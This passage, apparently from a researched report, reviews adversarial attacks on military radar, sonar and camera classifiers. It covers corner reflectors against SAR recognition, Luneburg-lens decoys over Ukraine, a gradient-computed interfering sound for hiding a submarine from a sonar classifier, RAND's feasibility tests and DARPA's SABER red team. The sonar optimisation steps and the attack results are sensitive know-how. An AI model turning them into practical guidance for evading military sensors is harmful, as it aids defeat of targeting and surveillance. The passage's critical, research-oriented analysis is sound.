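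Lemeire and colleagues conclude from the last row that the attack exploits weaknesses in the model and does not work merely by adding bright points. That is probably right, but the control, which places reflectors at random, may exaggerate the gap. In the arrangement published for one vehicle, all four reflectors are within 4 m of its centre. If the scene is about 30 m across, only about 6% of random positions are that close. Peng and colleagues had a success rate of 46% when the search for a scatterer's position began on the vehicle or in its shadow, and 21% when it began in the background. Random reflectors close to the vehicle would have been a stricter control.

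The attack transferred well from AConvNet. An arrangement computed on it fooled another network, AlexNet, in 77% of cases. Arrangements computed on the other networks generally transferred less well, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool.

As with the turtle, the failures may cluster on one side of the vehicle. If they were all adjacent, a 69% failure rate would leave a sector of about 110° from which the classifier still recognised the vehicle, and an aircraft that circled once would pass through that sector.

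The simulation ignores waves that bounce between the reflector and the hull. It also ignores that the vehicle can block the path between a reflector and the radar, so the true coverage may be smaller than calculated. The program may put a reflector on a hatch or in front of a gun sight. The attacker needs good estimates of the radar's specifications and has to realign the reflectors if the vehicle moves relative to its background.

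The team also did not calculate how bright a real 30 cm reflector would be beside a real tank. MSTAR stores brightness on a relative scale, so the team set the reflector's peak to half the brightness of a typical vehicle's brightest point. The reflector size needed to produce this brightness depends on the shape of the plates and the true strength of the vehicle's echo.

### What the wrong label is worth

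Any error counts as a success in all three attacks, but eight of the ten MSTAR types are armoured combat vehicles. If the classifier calls a T-72 tank a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a weapon programmed to attack armour will still attack it. Only two of the nine possible wrong labels, the truck and the bulldozer, might save the tank. If errors were spread evenly, an attack with a 69% success rate would produce one of those two labels in about 15% of cases. But errors on MSTAR tend to fall on a few labels, so the figure for a given vehicle could be much higher or lower.

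Reflectors also add bright spots to a radar image, so four of them around a tank should make the vehicle easier for a detector to find in a large image. To hide the vehicle, the attacker would have to weaken its echo. *Towards Physically Realizable* (2026) attacks SAR detectors this way, using computed patches of attenuation, and suggests that jamming could produce them.

### The missing test with a real radar

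In November 2025, Lemeire and colleagues reported that research on attacking SAR recognition had moved from editing images to simulating physical objects, but that no attack had been physically demonstrated. In their October 2026 revision, they still describe their own attack as validated only in simulation.

No demonstration appears to have been published since. *Towards Physically Realizable* predicts that physical use may be possible. A 2026 Chinese paper on attacks guided by amplitude modulation, *幅值调制引导的SAR图像对抗样本生成方法*, keeps its scatterers on the vehicle and limits their strength to what a radar could record. It reports an average success rate of 36% against ten models and checks the result by simulating radar echoes.

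Other researchers change the vehicle's own surface. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) adjusts the reflective properties of a digital vehicle in RaySAR, a radar image simulator, and describes physical use as a future possibility. Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, call the attacks of this period "pseudo-physical" because they apply a scattering model to finished images instead of including it in the actual imaging process. SAIPAS answers part of that objection by running the reflectors' signals through the imaging process, but it still adds the result to a finished image of the vehicle.

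The expensive part of the missing experiment would be a radar aircraft that can image the same vehicle from many directions, with and without corner reflectors. The reflectors themselves are cheap, simple to make and need no power. A useful trial would also include randomly placed reflectors near the vehicle and a classifier whose weights the attackers did not have.

### Transmitting instead of reflecting

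A reflector only returns the signal it receives, with a strength and position set by its shape and location, but an active device can change the signal. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) names added scatterers and jamming devices as the two ways current research tries to make SAR attacks physical. One such device is the phase-switched screen, a surface with an electronic circuit that rapidly switches its reflection as the radar's pulses arrive. The switching shifts part of the echo to other frequencies, so the radar's processor puts that energy in the wrong place in the image. By choosing the switching sequence, an attacker could try to draw a computed pattern in the image.

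*SAR-GPA* (2022) proposes to produce its perturbations with a metasurface, a thin sheet of many small elements that control the phase of the reflected wave. A team including Cai, Meng and Wang designed, built and measured a metasurface for jamming SAR images and camouflaging objects in them. Their work shows that such a sheet can alter a radar signal in a controlled way, but not that the alteration would change a classifier's label. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, in *基于有源干扰机的SAR智能识别对抗方法*, describe an attack on SAR recognition that uses an active jammer.

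Some radar classifiers use a range profile instead of an image. The profile records how much energy comes back from each distance along the line of sight. A radar that can separate points 25 cm apart records a 30 m aircraft seen from the front as a row of about 120 numbers, with peaks where the nose, engine intakes and tail reflect strongly. Other non-image classifiers use the Doppler signature, the pattern of frequency shifts that moving parts cause. A propeller tip that approaches the radar at 100 m/s shifts a 3.1 cm wave by about 6,500 Hz, and the rhythm of these shifts helps to tell a drone from a bird.

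In principle, a transmitter on the target could record the incoming pulse and send back altered copies. A copy delayed by 10 nanoseconds appears as an extra peak 1.5 m behind the transmitter, and a copy with a shifted frequency looks like a part moving at a different speed. Ordinary deceptive jamming already uses such copies to create false targets. An adversarial attack would use copies designed to make the classifier mistake one aircraft for another. This is harder than editing a data file because the false peaks add to a real echo that changes constantly as the aircraft turns, so the transmitter has to keep adjusting the copies.

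Ruan and colleagues cite an attack on range-profile recognition published by Teng Huang and others in 2020. In their own survey, they propose using signals with finely adjusted amplitude and phase to attack SAR recognition, and they treat practical use as still to come. Research on range profiles and Doppler signatures seems to be at a similar stage. It relies on simulation, and no measured attack on a military classifier of either kind appears to be public.

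### Radar decoys over Ukraine

Russia has used a much simpler form of radar deception on a large scale. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the unarmed decoys that Russia has included in its attacks since 2024, such as the foam Gerbera drone and the wooden Parodiya. Foam and wood reflect little, so both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a ball whose refractive index increases towards its centre. The lens focuses an incoming radar wave onto a point at the back of the ball, where a metal coating reflects it towards the radar. By the same formula for effective area, an ideal lens 20 cm across has a cross-section of about 13 m² at a wavelength of 3.1 cm. According to Maurin, the lens makes the decoy's signature close enough to that of an armed Shahed or Geran drone that defenders treat it as a threat.

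The lens strengthens the echo for every radar within its field of view, and every operator who looks at the screen sees the stronger echo. Like other decoys, it does not depend on the weaknesses of a particular model. It makes something harmless look like a target, whereas the attacks on MSTAR classifiers try to give a real target the wrong label.

Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks, and puts their price below $10,000. A Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least fifty times as much as the attacker. The Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so a decoy may cost up to four times as much as the Sting that destroys it. Even then, the decoy occupies a crew and an interceptor that might have stopped an armed drone.

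A classifier might in principle tell a decoy from an armed drone, because the decoy's lens produces a single strong point, whereas the armed drone's body, engine and propeller produce their own pattern of range and Doppler. A second sensor, such as a camera, could also help. Maurin expects a decoy's false signature to work best when the defence first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it. Before that, a decoy might give the defence a false picture, or at least take up an analyst's attention or a classifier's capacity until the system rejects it.

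Maurin calls these outcomes hypotheses. In Ukraine he saw Russian soldiers react to a fake radio call, but he writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He founded a company that develops decoys, so he would have had a commercial reason to claim more.

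## Interfering sound that misleads sonar classifiers

Radar is of little use under water because seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, and murky water limits cameras. Submarines, sea mines and underwater drones therefore rely mainly on sonar, which uses sound. The water also blocks the radio link to an operator. In *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024) note that an underwater vehicle has to interpret its sonar data without real-time supervision, so on an underwater weapon there might be nobody to correct a wrong label. Researchers have caused such errors with computed sounds and altered sonar images, but apparently only in simulations and on stored data.

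### From sound to a classifier's input

Passive sonar only listens, using a hydrophone, or underwater microphone, to pick up the noise of a vessel's engines, pumps and propeller. Software cuts the recording into short windows and measures the power at each frequency in each one. These measurements are placed side by side to form a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness showing power. A steady engine tone appears as a straight line. Because a spectrogram is an image, engineers can feed it to a classifier designed for photographs.

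Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. At a sound speed of 1,500 m/s, an echo from 75 m away returns after a tenth of a second. Side-scan sonar sends pulses to the left and right of a moving vehicle, and each pulse adds one row to an image of the seabed. An object appears as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it. If the sonar is 10 m above the seabed, a mine half a metre high and 40 m away casts a shadow about 2 m long.

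Low-frequency sound travels further but shows less detail. Synthetic aperture sonar eases this trade-off by combining echoes from along the vehicle's track, much as synthetic aperture radar does.

### What navies are known to use

Mine hunting is the best documented naval use of sonar classifiers. The subtitle of *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024) refers to lessons from "operationally applying" automatic target recognition to side-scan sonar in mine countermeasures. The system may not have used a learned model, since target recognition can also run on hand-written rules. But Blanford and Williams report in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers* that convolutional networks are increasingly common in target recognition for synthetic aperture sonar. According to Aubard and colleagues, such software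 traditionally analysed the data after a mission, and developers are now moving it onto the vehicle so that it can react during the survey.

Much less information is public about recognising vessels by their noise. A survey by Hummel et al. (2024) shows a rising number of papers on the subject and cites learned methods that outperform older ones, but papers are poor evidence of what a navy has installed. No public source seems to confirm that a torpedo's guidance or a ship's torpedo warning system uses a learned model.

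The open recordings of vessel noise are also civilian. *Guiding the underwater acoustic target recognition with interpretable contrastive learning* (2024) describes the two main collections. ShipsEar has nearly three hours of recordings from 11 types of vessel, such as ferries, dredgers and mussel boats. DeepShip has 47 hours from 265 cargo ships, tankers, tugs and passenger ships. For active sonar, *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) reports a lack of open datasets, and its model was first trained on sounds recorded in air. However, the 19 sonar datasets that Aubard and colleagues review include open collections of side-scan images. A navy with its own recordings of submarines could train a classifier quite different from the ones researchers attack.

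### A second sound source near the submarine

The most detailed study of an attack through the water comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, imagine a submarine that has to pass a hydrophone connected to a classifier. A second source, the interferer, emits a sound that should make the classifier report no submarine. The program looks for the signal f that maximises

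L(Φ(ŝ), y)

subject to

∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + f(t)·δ(x − x_i) + g(t)·δ(x − x_s)

s(t) = u(x_d, t)

ŝ = 10·log₁₀|STFT(s)|²

and to the condition that f contains only frequencies in an allowed band.

- f is the interferer's signal, the only thing that the program can change, and g is the submarine's signal.
- u is the sound pressure at place x and time t, and c is the speed of sound. The first constraint is the wave equation. The term c²∇²u describes how a pressure difference between a point and its surroundings drives the wave onwards.
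- δ concentrates each source at a point: x_i for the interferer and x_s for the submarine.
- s is the signal that reaches the detector at x_d, and ŝ is its spectrogram in decibels. STFT stands for short-time Fourier transform, the window-by-window measurement of frequencies described above.
- Φ is the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss.

Because the wave equation stands between the attacker's signal and the classifier, the program can only produce spectrograms that some real sound would cause, at least in the simulated sea. The search runs as follows:

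1. The program calculates once how sound from each source position arrives at the detector.
2. It starts with a silent interferer.
3. It computes the received sound, the spectrogram and the loss, and then the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the 6,000 values that make up one second of f.
4. It changes f in the direction that raises the loss, and removes any frequencies outside the allowed band.
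5. Every ten rounds it checks the label. It stops when the label is wrong, or after 100 rounds.

The formula does not penalize a loud signal, but the interference usually stays weak because the search starts from silence and stops soon after it succeeds.

The first step, calculating how a single click from the interferer would arrive, saves most of the computing time. Sounds in this model add up, so the program can then treat any signal as a series of clicks of different strengths. This made each calculation of the loss about 70 to 140 times faster, and the team computed roughly 2,400 signals in a few hours.

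The team started with three classifiers trained on photographs, including InceptionV3, the one that labelled the turtle a rifle. They retrained the final layers on spectrograms, then tested the classifiers on 800 new spectrograms.

| Classifier | Accuracy without interferer | Accuracy with interferer |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 97.8% | 0% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.5% | 0% |
| VGG-19 | 95.9% | 0.1% |

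The attack changed the label of every spectrogram that the first two classifiers had labeled correctly, and of all but one for the third. In one example, InceptionV3 was 99% confident that a 260 Hz tone came from an intruder. An interfering signal with about a tenth of the tone's amplitude, or about 1% of its power, reduced that confidence to 0.01%.

In another example, the submarine emitted a 70 Hz tone and the interferer was restricted to frequencies above 100 Hz, so the interferer could not cancel the tone as noise-cancelling headphones do. It had to change the classifier's label by adding weak sound at other frequencies. The decibel scale may help with this, because on that scale weak sound changes quiet frequency bands more than loud ones. Adding 0.01 to a band with a received power of 1 raises it by 0.04 dB, but the same addition raises a band with a power of 0.0001 by 20 dB.

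### What the simulation left out

The classifiers distinguished between pure tones that stood in for real vessels. Each tone had one of 80 frequencies from 10 to 800 Hz, and the team labelled those up to 400 Hz malicious and the rest benign. The attack worked on both classes, making malicious tones look benign and benign tones look malicious.

The simulated sea was a flat square, 100 m on each side, with a constant speed of sound and no echoes from the surface or seabed. The attacker knew every position and had white-box access to the classifier. The published coordinates put the interferer about 8 m from the submarine, exactly on the line to the detector. Military submarines are typically many times longer than that, so treating one as a point is a rough approximation at this distance.

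Each window of the spectrogram lasted about 11 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle of a 70 Hz tone. Passive sonar used to detect engine tones would normally use much longer windows to separate nearby frequencies. Nobody has shown how well the attack works on spectrograms with these longer windows.

The attacker also knew the background noise in advance, which no submarine crew could. Bassett and colleagues added random noise to each spectrogram and then computed a separate interfering signal for each result. They did not look for a "universal" signal that works in any background noise, leaving that to later work. The obvious way to look for one would be to average over many noise samples and positions, as the turtle method did over camera angles, but this would probably require a louder signal.

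### Edited spectrograms of recorded ships

*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of real ships but did not model how an attacker's sound would reach the hydrophone. The researchers cut the ShipsEar and DeepShip recordings into five-second pieces, turned each into a spectrogram, and edited the stored values using white-box access to the classifier. They attacked the classifier with the fast gradient sign method and with projected gradient descent, which repeats that method in small steps.

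Feng and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks, ResNet and DenseNet, and two transformers, STM and UATRT, which can relate distant parts of a spectrogram to each other. Without an attack, all four labelled over 90% of the ShipsEar test pieces correctly. The table gives the models' accuracy on ShipsEar under the repeated attack, at three of the strengths tested.

| Classifier | Strength 0.01 | Strength 0.03 | Strength 0.06 |
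|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 84% | 25% | 7% |
| DenseNet | 53% | 5% | 3% |
| STM | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| UATRT | 8% | 0% | 0% |

With five classes, random guessing would score about 20%. At the lowest strength, the changes had less than 1% of the original spectrogram's power, yet they ruined the accuracy of both transformers and left ResNet's mostly intact. An alternative input that compresses the spectrum into fewer numbers was harder to attack at low strengths, but at the highest strength accuracy fell below 30% with either input.

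One of the five classes is background noise, so some of the errors are more interesting than confusing a tanker with a cargo ship. In the team's illustrated examples, ResNet labelled a working boat and a large passenger or vehicle carrier as background noise, which amounts to a hiding attack. It also labelled real background noise as a ship. These are single examples, and the team did not set out to produce either error.

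Feng and colleagues infer from the power ratios that a person could not hear the changes, but they report no listening test. It is also doubtful whether any sound would produce the edited spectrograms, because the attack raises some values and lowers others. An underwater loudspeaker can raise the power at a frequency by adding sound, but it can lower it only by sending a wave that arrives in opposite phase and cancels part of the ship's noise. Bassett's method stays within this limit because its program controls only the loudspeaker.

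### Side-scan images of the seabed

Ma, Jiang and Yu (2023), in *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification*, build some physics into an attack on images. A Lambertian surface scatters sound evenly enough that the strength of its echo depends on how squarely it faces the source. In its usual form, the model for side-scan sonar is

I = E·R·cos θ

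where I is the brightness of a point in the image, E the strength of the sound that reaches it, R the share that the material reflects, and θ the angle between the incoming sound and a line perpendicular to the surface. A surface that faces the sonar squarely returns twice as much as the same material tilted by 60°.

The attack splits a recorded image into three parameters, uses the gradient to adjust them, and recombines them into a new image. The team collected images in three categories and trained a ResNet-101 classifier on them. A single adjustment cut its accuracy to 7%, and repeated adjustments cut it to zero. The targeted version produced the chosen label in 97% of cases. The tests were digital and used one set of images, and the attacker had only two wrong labels to choose from.

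An attacker who lays a mine could change its coating, which affects R, or its shape, which affects θ. The third parameter, E, is the strength of the incoming sound. It depends on the enemy's sonar and the water, so a pattern that relies on E cannot be built into a mine. A smooth steel case can reflect sound more like a mirror than the model assumes.

The attacker also has to deal with changing viewpoints. *Learning Which Side to Scan* (2024) explains that an object's appearance in side-scan images depends strongly on its shape and the viewing angle, so operators typically program an underwater drone to inspect it from many sides. A mine that looks like a rock on the first pass would have to look like one on every other pass too. The SAR results suggest that this would be difficult, because success fell sharply when the attacker did not know the radar's direction.

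Aubard and colleagues found only four papers on adversarial attacks and sonar. Their count includes the studies by Feng's and Ma's teams but misses Bassett's. The other two papers they counted mainly try to make detectors more robust. One of them, *ROSAR* (2024), retrained a side-scan detector on computed errors that resemble signal loss and improved its robustness by up to 1.85%.

The signal loss itself happened at sea, when an underwater vehicle was at the surface in windy weather and its sonar transducers kept coming out of the water. This left black lines across the images, and the detector missed a wall. The lines were an out-of-distribution input that nobody had computed, but they show that a real sonar can record something that makes a learned detector fail.

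### Would an interfering sound survive the sea?

No one appears to have published a test of a computed attack on a sonar classifier in a tank, a lake or the sea. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), a survey, still lists robustness to attack as a direction for research. A small trial seems possible, since researchers have already recorded hours of boat noise in a Chinese lake to train classifiers. They could play a computed signal near a moving boat and compare its effect with that of random noise of the same strength.

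Echoes would be the first difficulty. Suppose a source and a hydrophone are both 50 m deep and 1 km apart. Sound reaches the hydrophone directly and by reflecting off the surface, a path about 5 m longer. A calm surface inverts the wave it reflects, so the two arrivals nearly cancel at about 306 Hz and its multiples. If the source descends to 60 m, the lowest cancellation frequency drops to about 255 Hz, and the hydrophone picks up the 306 Hz sound clearly. A signal that depends on a precise balance between frequencies could lose that balance when the submarine changes depth by 10 m. Echoes from the seabed add further cancellations.

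Small errors in the crew's estimate of the hydrophone's position may matter little. An error of 1 m shifts the arrival of the sound by 0.7 milliseconds, a small part of even an 11-millisecond window. This would barely change the spectrogram where the interferer fills frequencies at which the submarine is quiet. If both are loud at the same frequency, however, the result depends on how the two waves line up, and at 1,000 Hz an error of 40 cm is more than a quarter of a wavelength. A crew that has no idea where the hydrophone is cannot calculate the echoes.

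Temperature has a similar effect. Sound speeds up by roughly 3 m/s for each degree of warming, which over 1 km changes the arrival time by 1.3 milliseconds, or a third of a cycle at 260 Hz. Much of this error cancels if the interferer is close to the submarine, because both sounds take almost the same path and shift together, but not if it is far away. Layers where the temperature changes sharply also bend the sound's path.

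The ocean's unpredictable background noise can spoil an attacker's carefully computed signal. The 2026 survey points out that it also makes attacks harder to detect, because a defence that looks for unusual statistics has to work in an ocean whose statistics keep changing. Classifiers can already mistake dolphin and whale sounds for machinery.

The attack would also have to last. A submarine at 5 knots takes about 13 minutes to cross a circle 2 km wide. In that time, a classifier that works on one-second pieces of sound would produce nearly 800 labels. Even if the interference worked 99% of the time, about eight labels would be correct, and an alert operator might need only a few to notice the submarine.

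### The emitter can reveal itself

A submarine survives by being quiet, and an interfering signal adds sound. A signal with 1% of the power of the submarine's tone is weak only relative to that tone. The submarine's crew may gain something from changing the classifier's label if a hydrophone can already detect the submarine, but any extra sound is a risk if the submarine is quieter than the surrounding sea.

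The sound also reaches every other listener in the area, including human operators and any classifier the signal was not designed to fool. Bassett and colleagues report that in many cases the interfering signal was visually indistinguishable from the background noise, but that judgement applies to the simulated detector. A hydrophone closer to the interferer would receive a stronger signal.

Naval sonars often use arrays of many hydrophones, which compare arrival times to work out the direction of a sound. An array can pick up sound from one direction and suppress noise from others. If the interferer is well to one side of the submarine, the array may separate the two and give the classifier the submarine's sound almost undisturbed. This would not help in Bassett's arrangement, because both sources lie in the same direction. They line up for only one detector at a time, but a second array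 1 km off to the side would probably still be unable to separate them, because the 8 m gap would span less than half a degree. By contrast, an interferer on another vessel 200 m from the submarine would appear about 11° away from it.

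## RAND's feasibility study and DARPA's SABER red team

Opponents may not choose to use an attack even if it works in an experiment. In a study for RAND finished in August 2021, Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding attacks pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, because they are hard to carry out and cheaper conventional methods often work better. DARPA, however, describes the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems as "largely unknown" on the web page for its *SABER* research programme, and is now paying companies to attack autonomous vehicles and drones in field exercises to assess those risks.

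### A Jeep, a drone and printed patches

In RAND's scenario, American forces use cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted communications to search for one valuable enemy asset. Software combines the detections for people to check, and the enemy tries to make the software miss the asset.

For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 m). They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The patches were meant to fool three detectors that used Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design. Each detector was trained on a different set of overhead images, and the team had white-box access to all three.

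When the team pasted the patches into stored images, detection fell to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patches had an effect only up to about 100 feet (30 m). Within that range, the detectors in the published examples reported two objects instead of one, so a weapon would still have had something to aim at. The team gives no success rate for the outdoor trial. Two of the detectors were not designed for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep without patches as a building.

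A munition flying at 200 km/h covers the last 30 m in about half a second, so with a similar camera, these patches would start to work only when it had almost arrived.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated that, for surveillance from as far as 250 km away, a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field. That seems too large for any camera that can still recognise a Jeep. Suppose a patch must be about 50 pixels wide, roughly the width of Shrestha's decals when they worked well. If it were as wide as an American football field, about 49 m, each pixel would cover about a metre of ground and the Jeep would be four or five pixels long. At 30 cm per pixel, where the Jeep is about 15 pixels long, the patch would have to be 15 m wide. That is still much too big for a vehicle, so the conclusion holds even if the estimate is too high.

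The study also argues that a patch would not protect a moving vehicle even if it worked in 99% of frames. At 30 frames per second, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which is enough to build a track. This assumes that the patch's failures are spread evenly. In ten minutes of video, the failures would total six seconds, and if they all came from one viewing angle, the vehicle could stay hidden for the rest.

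### Simulated reflectors

RAND's radar test was entirely digital. The team trained a detector called RetinaNet to find and label the ten MSTAR vehicles in larger radar scenes, then added the simulated echo of a corner reflector one foot wide. They set the reflector's radar cross-section at 500 m², about 14 times that of the similarly sized triangular reflector described earlier. Square plates and a somewhat shorter wavelength would explain the difference.

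| Position of the reflectors | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| At random in the scene | 57% |
| At the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| At the centre, after retraining | 56% |

The third row comes close to a control that Lemeire's experiment lacked, because the random reflectors there probably stood well away from the vehicle most of the time. RAND's central position lowered the detector's score by 25 points, even though it was not computed against the model. Some of the success of Lemeire's computed arrangements may therefore come from the reflectors being close to the vehicle, although the two studies used different models and measures.

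Retraining restored almost all the lost precision, but the task was easy because the reflector was always in the same place. The study did not test a retrained model against reflectors that the opponent had moved.

Zhang and colleagues think reflectors are a poor way to hide something, because a bright spot attracts attention and may prompt the other side to send a camera. They also considered transmitters that can insert noise or false information anywhere in a radar image. Such a transmitter could fool human analysts as well as software, so its owner would have no reason to use a signal that fools only the software. This is their strongest argument against computed attacks, and it applies whichever recognition model the enemy uses.

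### Computed noise against ordinary static

The study measured a computed attack against cheaper alternatives only for intercepted speech. The team took recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and altered them in four ways before a model tried to identify who was talking:

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise | 70% |
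| Static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by just 10% seriously impaired the model, though a human listener would not notice the difference. The attack requires no knowledge of the enemy's software. The defender could respond by training the model on recordings with many different sampling rates.

The comparison is unfair to the computed noise. That attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, was designed to fool models that transcribe speech, but the team tested it on a model that identifies speakers. In the team's tests against a transcription model, it could succeed every time. In one example, the model transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although the recording sounded unchanged.

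But the attack needed white-box access, and it failed when the team played the sound into a microphone and sent it by radio. So the practical conclusion was reasonable in 2021, even though the table exaggerates the difference. Zhang and colleagues noted that a newer black-box attack had reportedly succeeded 70% to 100% of the time with sound played through the air, and they thought attacks on speech systems might be approaching military relevance. Experimenters typically ran such tests in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

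For cameras, which matter more for autonomous weapons, the study does not compare adversarial patches with conventional concealment. The team did not film the Jeep under a camouflage net or a plain tarpaulin, or compare the price of a net with that of a computed patch. Conventional concealment would plausibly be cheaper and more reliable, as the team argues, but they did not measure this.

### Secrecy, several sensors and speed

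Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon protect its models' weights and training data above all. Their own test of how much knowledge helps an attacker supports this only modestly, and they acknowledge that the advantage was minor.

They also tested a way to limit the damage if an opponent steals a model. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and keeps all but one in reserve. With three such models, accuracy under a black-box attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The reserve models had learned from fewer examples and were easier to fool, so the team would use this method only if theft seemed likely.

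Combining sensors looks more promising, because a printed patch that confuses a camera does nothing to a radar. But Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on a simple majority vote among the sensors. They cite a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its label for her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict in time that she would cross the car's path. Nobody had attacked the system, but according to the study, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

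The RAND study predicts that both sides will keep adapting, as they did with radar and radio countermeasures in the Second World War. Once an army notices an attack, it may need days or weeks to develop a response, but it can then distribute a software update within hours. Noticing the attack may take much longer, because an attack that successfully hides an object leaves no detection to examine. The study therefore recommends that people look for patterns in the software's failures.

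### Which conclusions have aged

All of RAND's models date from 2021 or earlier. The knowledge test used a small three-layer network, which the team chose mainly because it was quick to train. The exact percentages from these tests are weak evidence about the software an army would deploy in 2026.

Later experiments, such as the one with Shrestha's printed decal, support the finding that patches transfer poorly to real objects. The claim that an army could not work a computed pattern into a vehicle's camouflage paint now looks weaker, because Lou's and Fang's teams have since designed whole-vehicle camouflage that greatly reduced detection, though only in digital tests and on small model vehicles.

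RAND's scenario is also dated. It involved a surveillance system that looks for one asset and passes its findings to people. Ukraine's Hornet drones fly to within a few hundred metres of ordinary trucks, which gives the camera a much better view of any pattern and leaves much less time for a second sensor or a human analyst to correct a mistake.

### What DARPA wants to test

DARPA has similar doubts about laboratory results. The solicitation for Bastian's programme treats them as an upper bound and calls it an open question whether attacks can reach that bound in practice. It notes that most earlier work assumes the attacker already has the model's weights and can control its input. But Bastian does not dismiss the danger. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he says that nobody has fully explored "how an adversary can combine these things" to cause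 real harm.

SABER is therefore building a red team, a group that plays the opponent in a test. It will attack two existing systems in exercises lasting nine months each:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Camera, thermal camera, GPS, lidar, radar and a vegetation sensor | Camera and possibly a thermal camera |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed on the way to a goal | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions completed |
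| Planned location | West Coast | East Coast |

The red team can use four kinds of technique, alone or in combination. Physical techniques change the scene, for instance with a patch printed on glare-resistant material. Adversarial AI techniques compute the pattern for such a patch. The team can also break into computers to copy a model's weights or corrupt its training data, and use electronic warfare to disturb the sensors. Under the rules, every attack has to work through the AI, so a hacker may alter the camera data to make the vehicle steer wrongly but may not take over the steering directly.

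The organisers will vary how much the red team knows. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Grey-box usually means partial knowledge, and hidden-box usually means the attacker cannot even submit inputs to the model and see the outputs. According to the solicitation, the red team will not receive passwords or weights in advance, so it may have to steal such information. RAND fixed its five levels of knowledge at the start, but SABER can also measure how much effort it takes to get from one level to the next.

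The exercises will also test RAND's confidence in multiple sensors as a defense. DARPA told bidders that the red team would need to consider effects on several sensors. The ground vehicle should be harder to attack than the drone, which may have only one or two kinds of sensor, because a pattern that misleads the vehicle's camera leaves its lidar's distance measurements unchanged. DARPA will also consider the decisions of a human supervisor.

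### How SABER scores an attack

Bastian's measure of the red team's effectiveness is

R = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

- P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower value is better for the attacker.
- T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- C is the cost, scaled in the same way.
- θ_P, θ_T and θ_C are weights that add up to 1 and set how much each factor counts.

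Suppose a drone normally completes 80% of its missions. A quick, cheap patch cuts this to 60%, so P is 0.75, and the organisers rate its time at 0.2 and its cost at 0.1. A slow, expensive intrusion into the training data cuts the rate from 80% to 20%, so P is 0.25, and its ratings are 0.9 for time and 0.8 for cost.

| Attack | R with equal weights | R with 80% of the weight on performance |
|---|---|---|
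| Patch | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Intrusion | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| No attack at all | 3.0 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, doing nothing gets the best score, because it takes no time and costs nothing. The organisers will have to give performance enough weight to avoid this. They plan to set the weights according to how an army would use each system, so a published score would mean little without the weights. By the last experiment in each exercise, they want R to be 40% above its starting value, which means reducing the weighted sum by 29%.

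### Contracts, but no published results

DARPA awarded the first known contracts under Bastian's programme on 1 February 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to the award notice. A second contract, worth $4.7 million, probably went to Lockheed Martin. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported the company's participation in March in *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the American software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three awards total about $12.6 million.

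The programme is due to last 24 months, with four months of preparation before the first exercise. DARPA had planned to begin in November 2025. If the programme began with the February contracts instead, the ground vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027.

No results from SABER appear to be public as of December 2026. This is weak evidence about whether the attacks work, because the exercises are open only to people with a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. The findings may go directly to the government bodies that SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists as partners, including the Pentagon's office for operational testing and the National Security Agency.

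### How far the two bodies disagree

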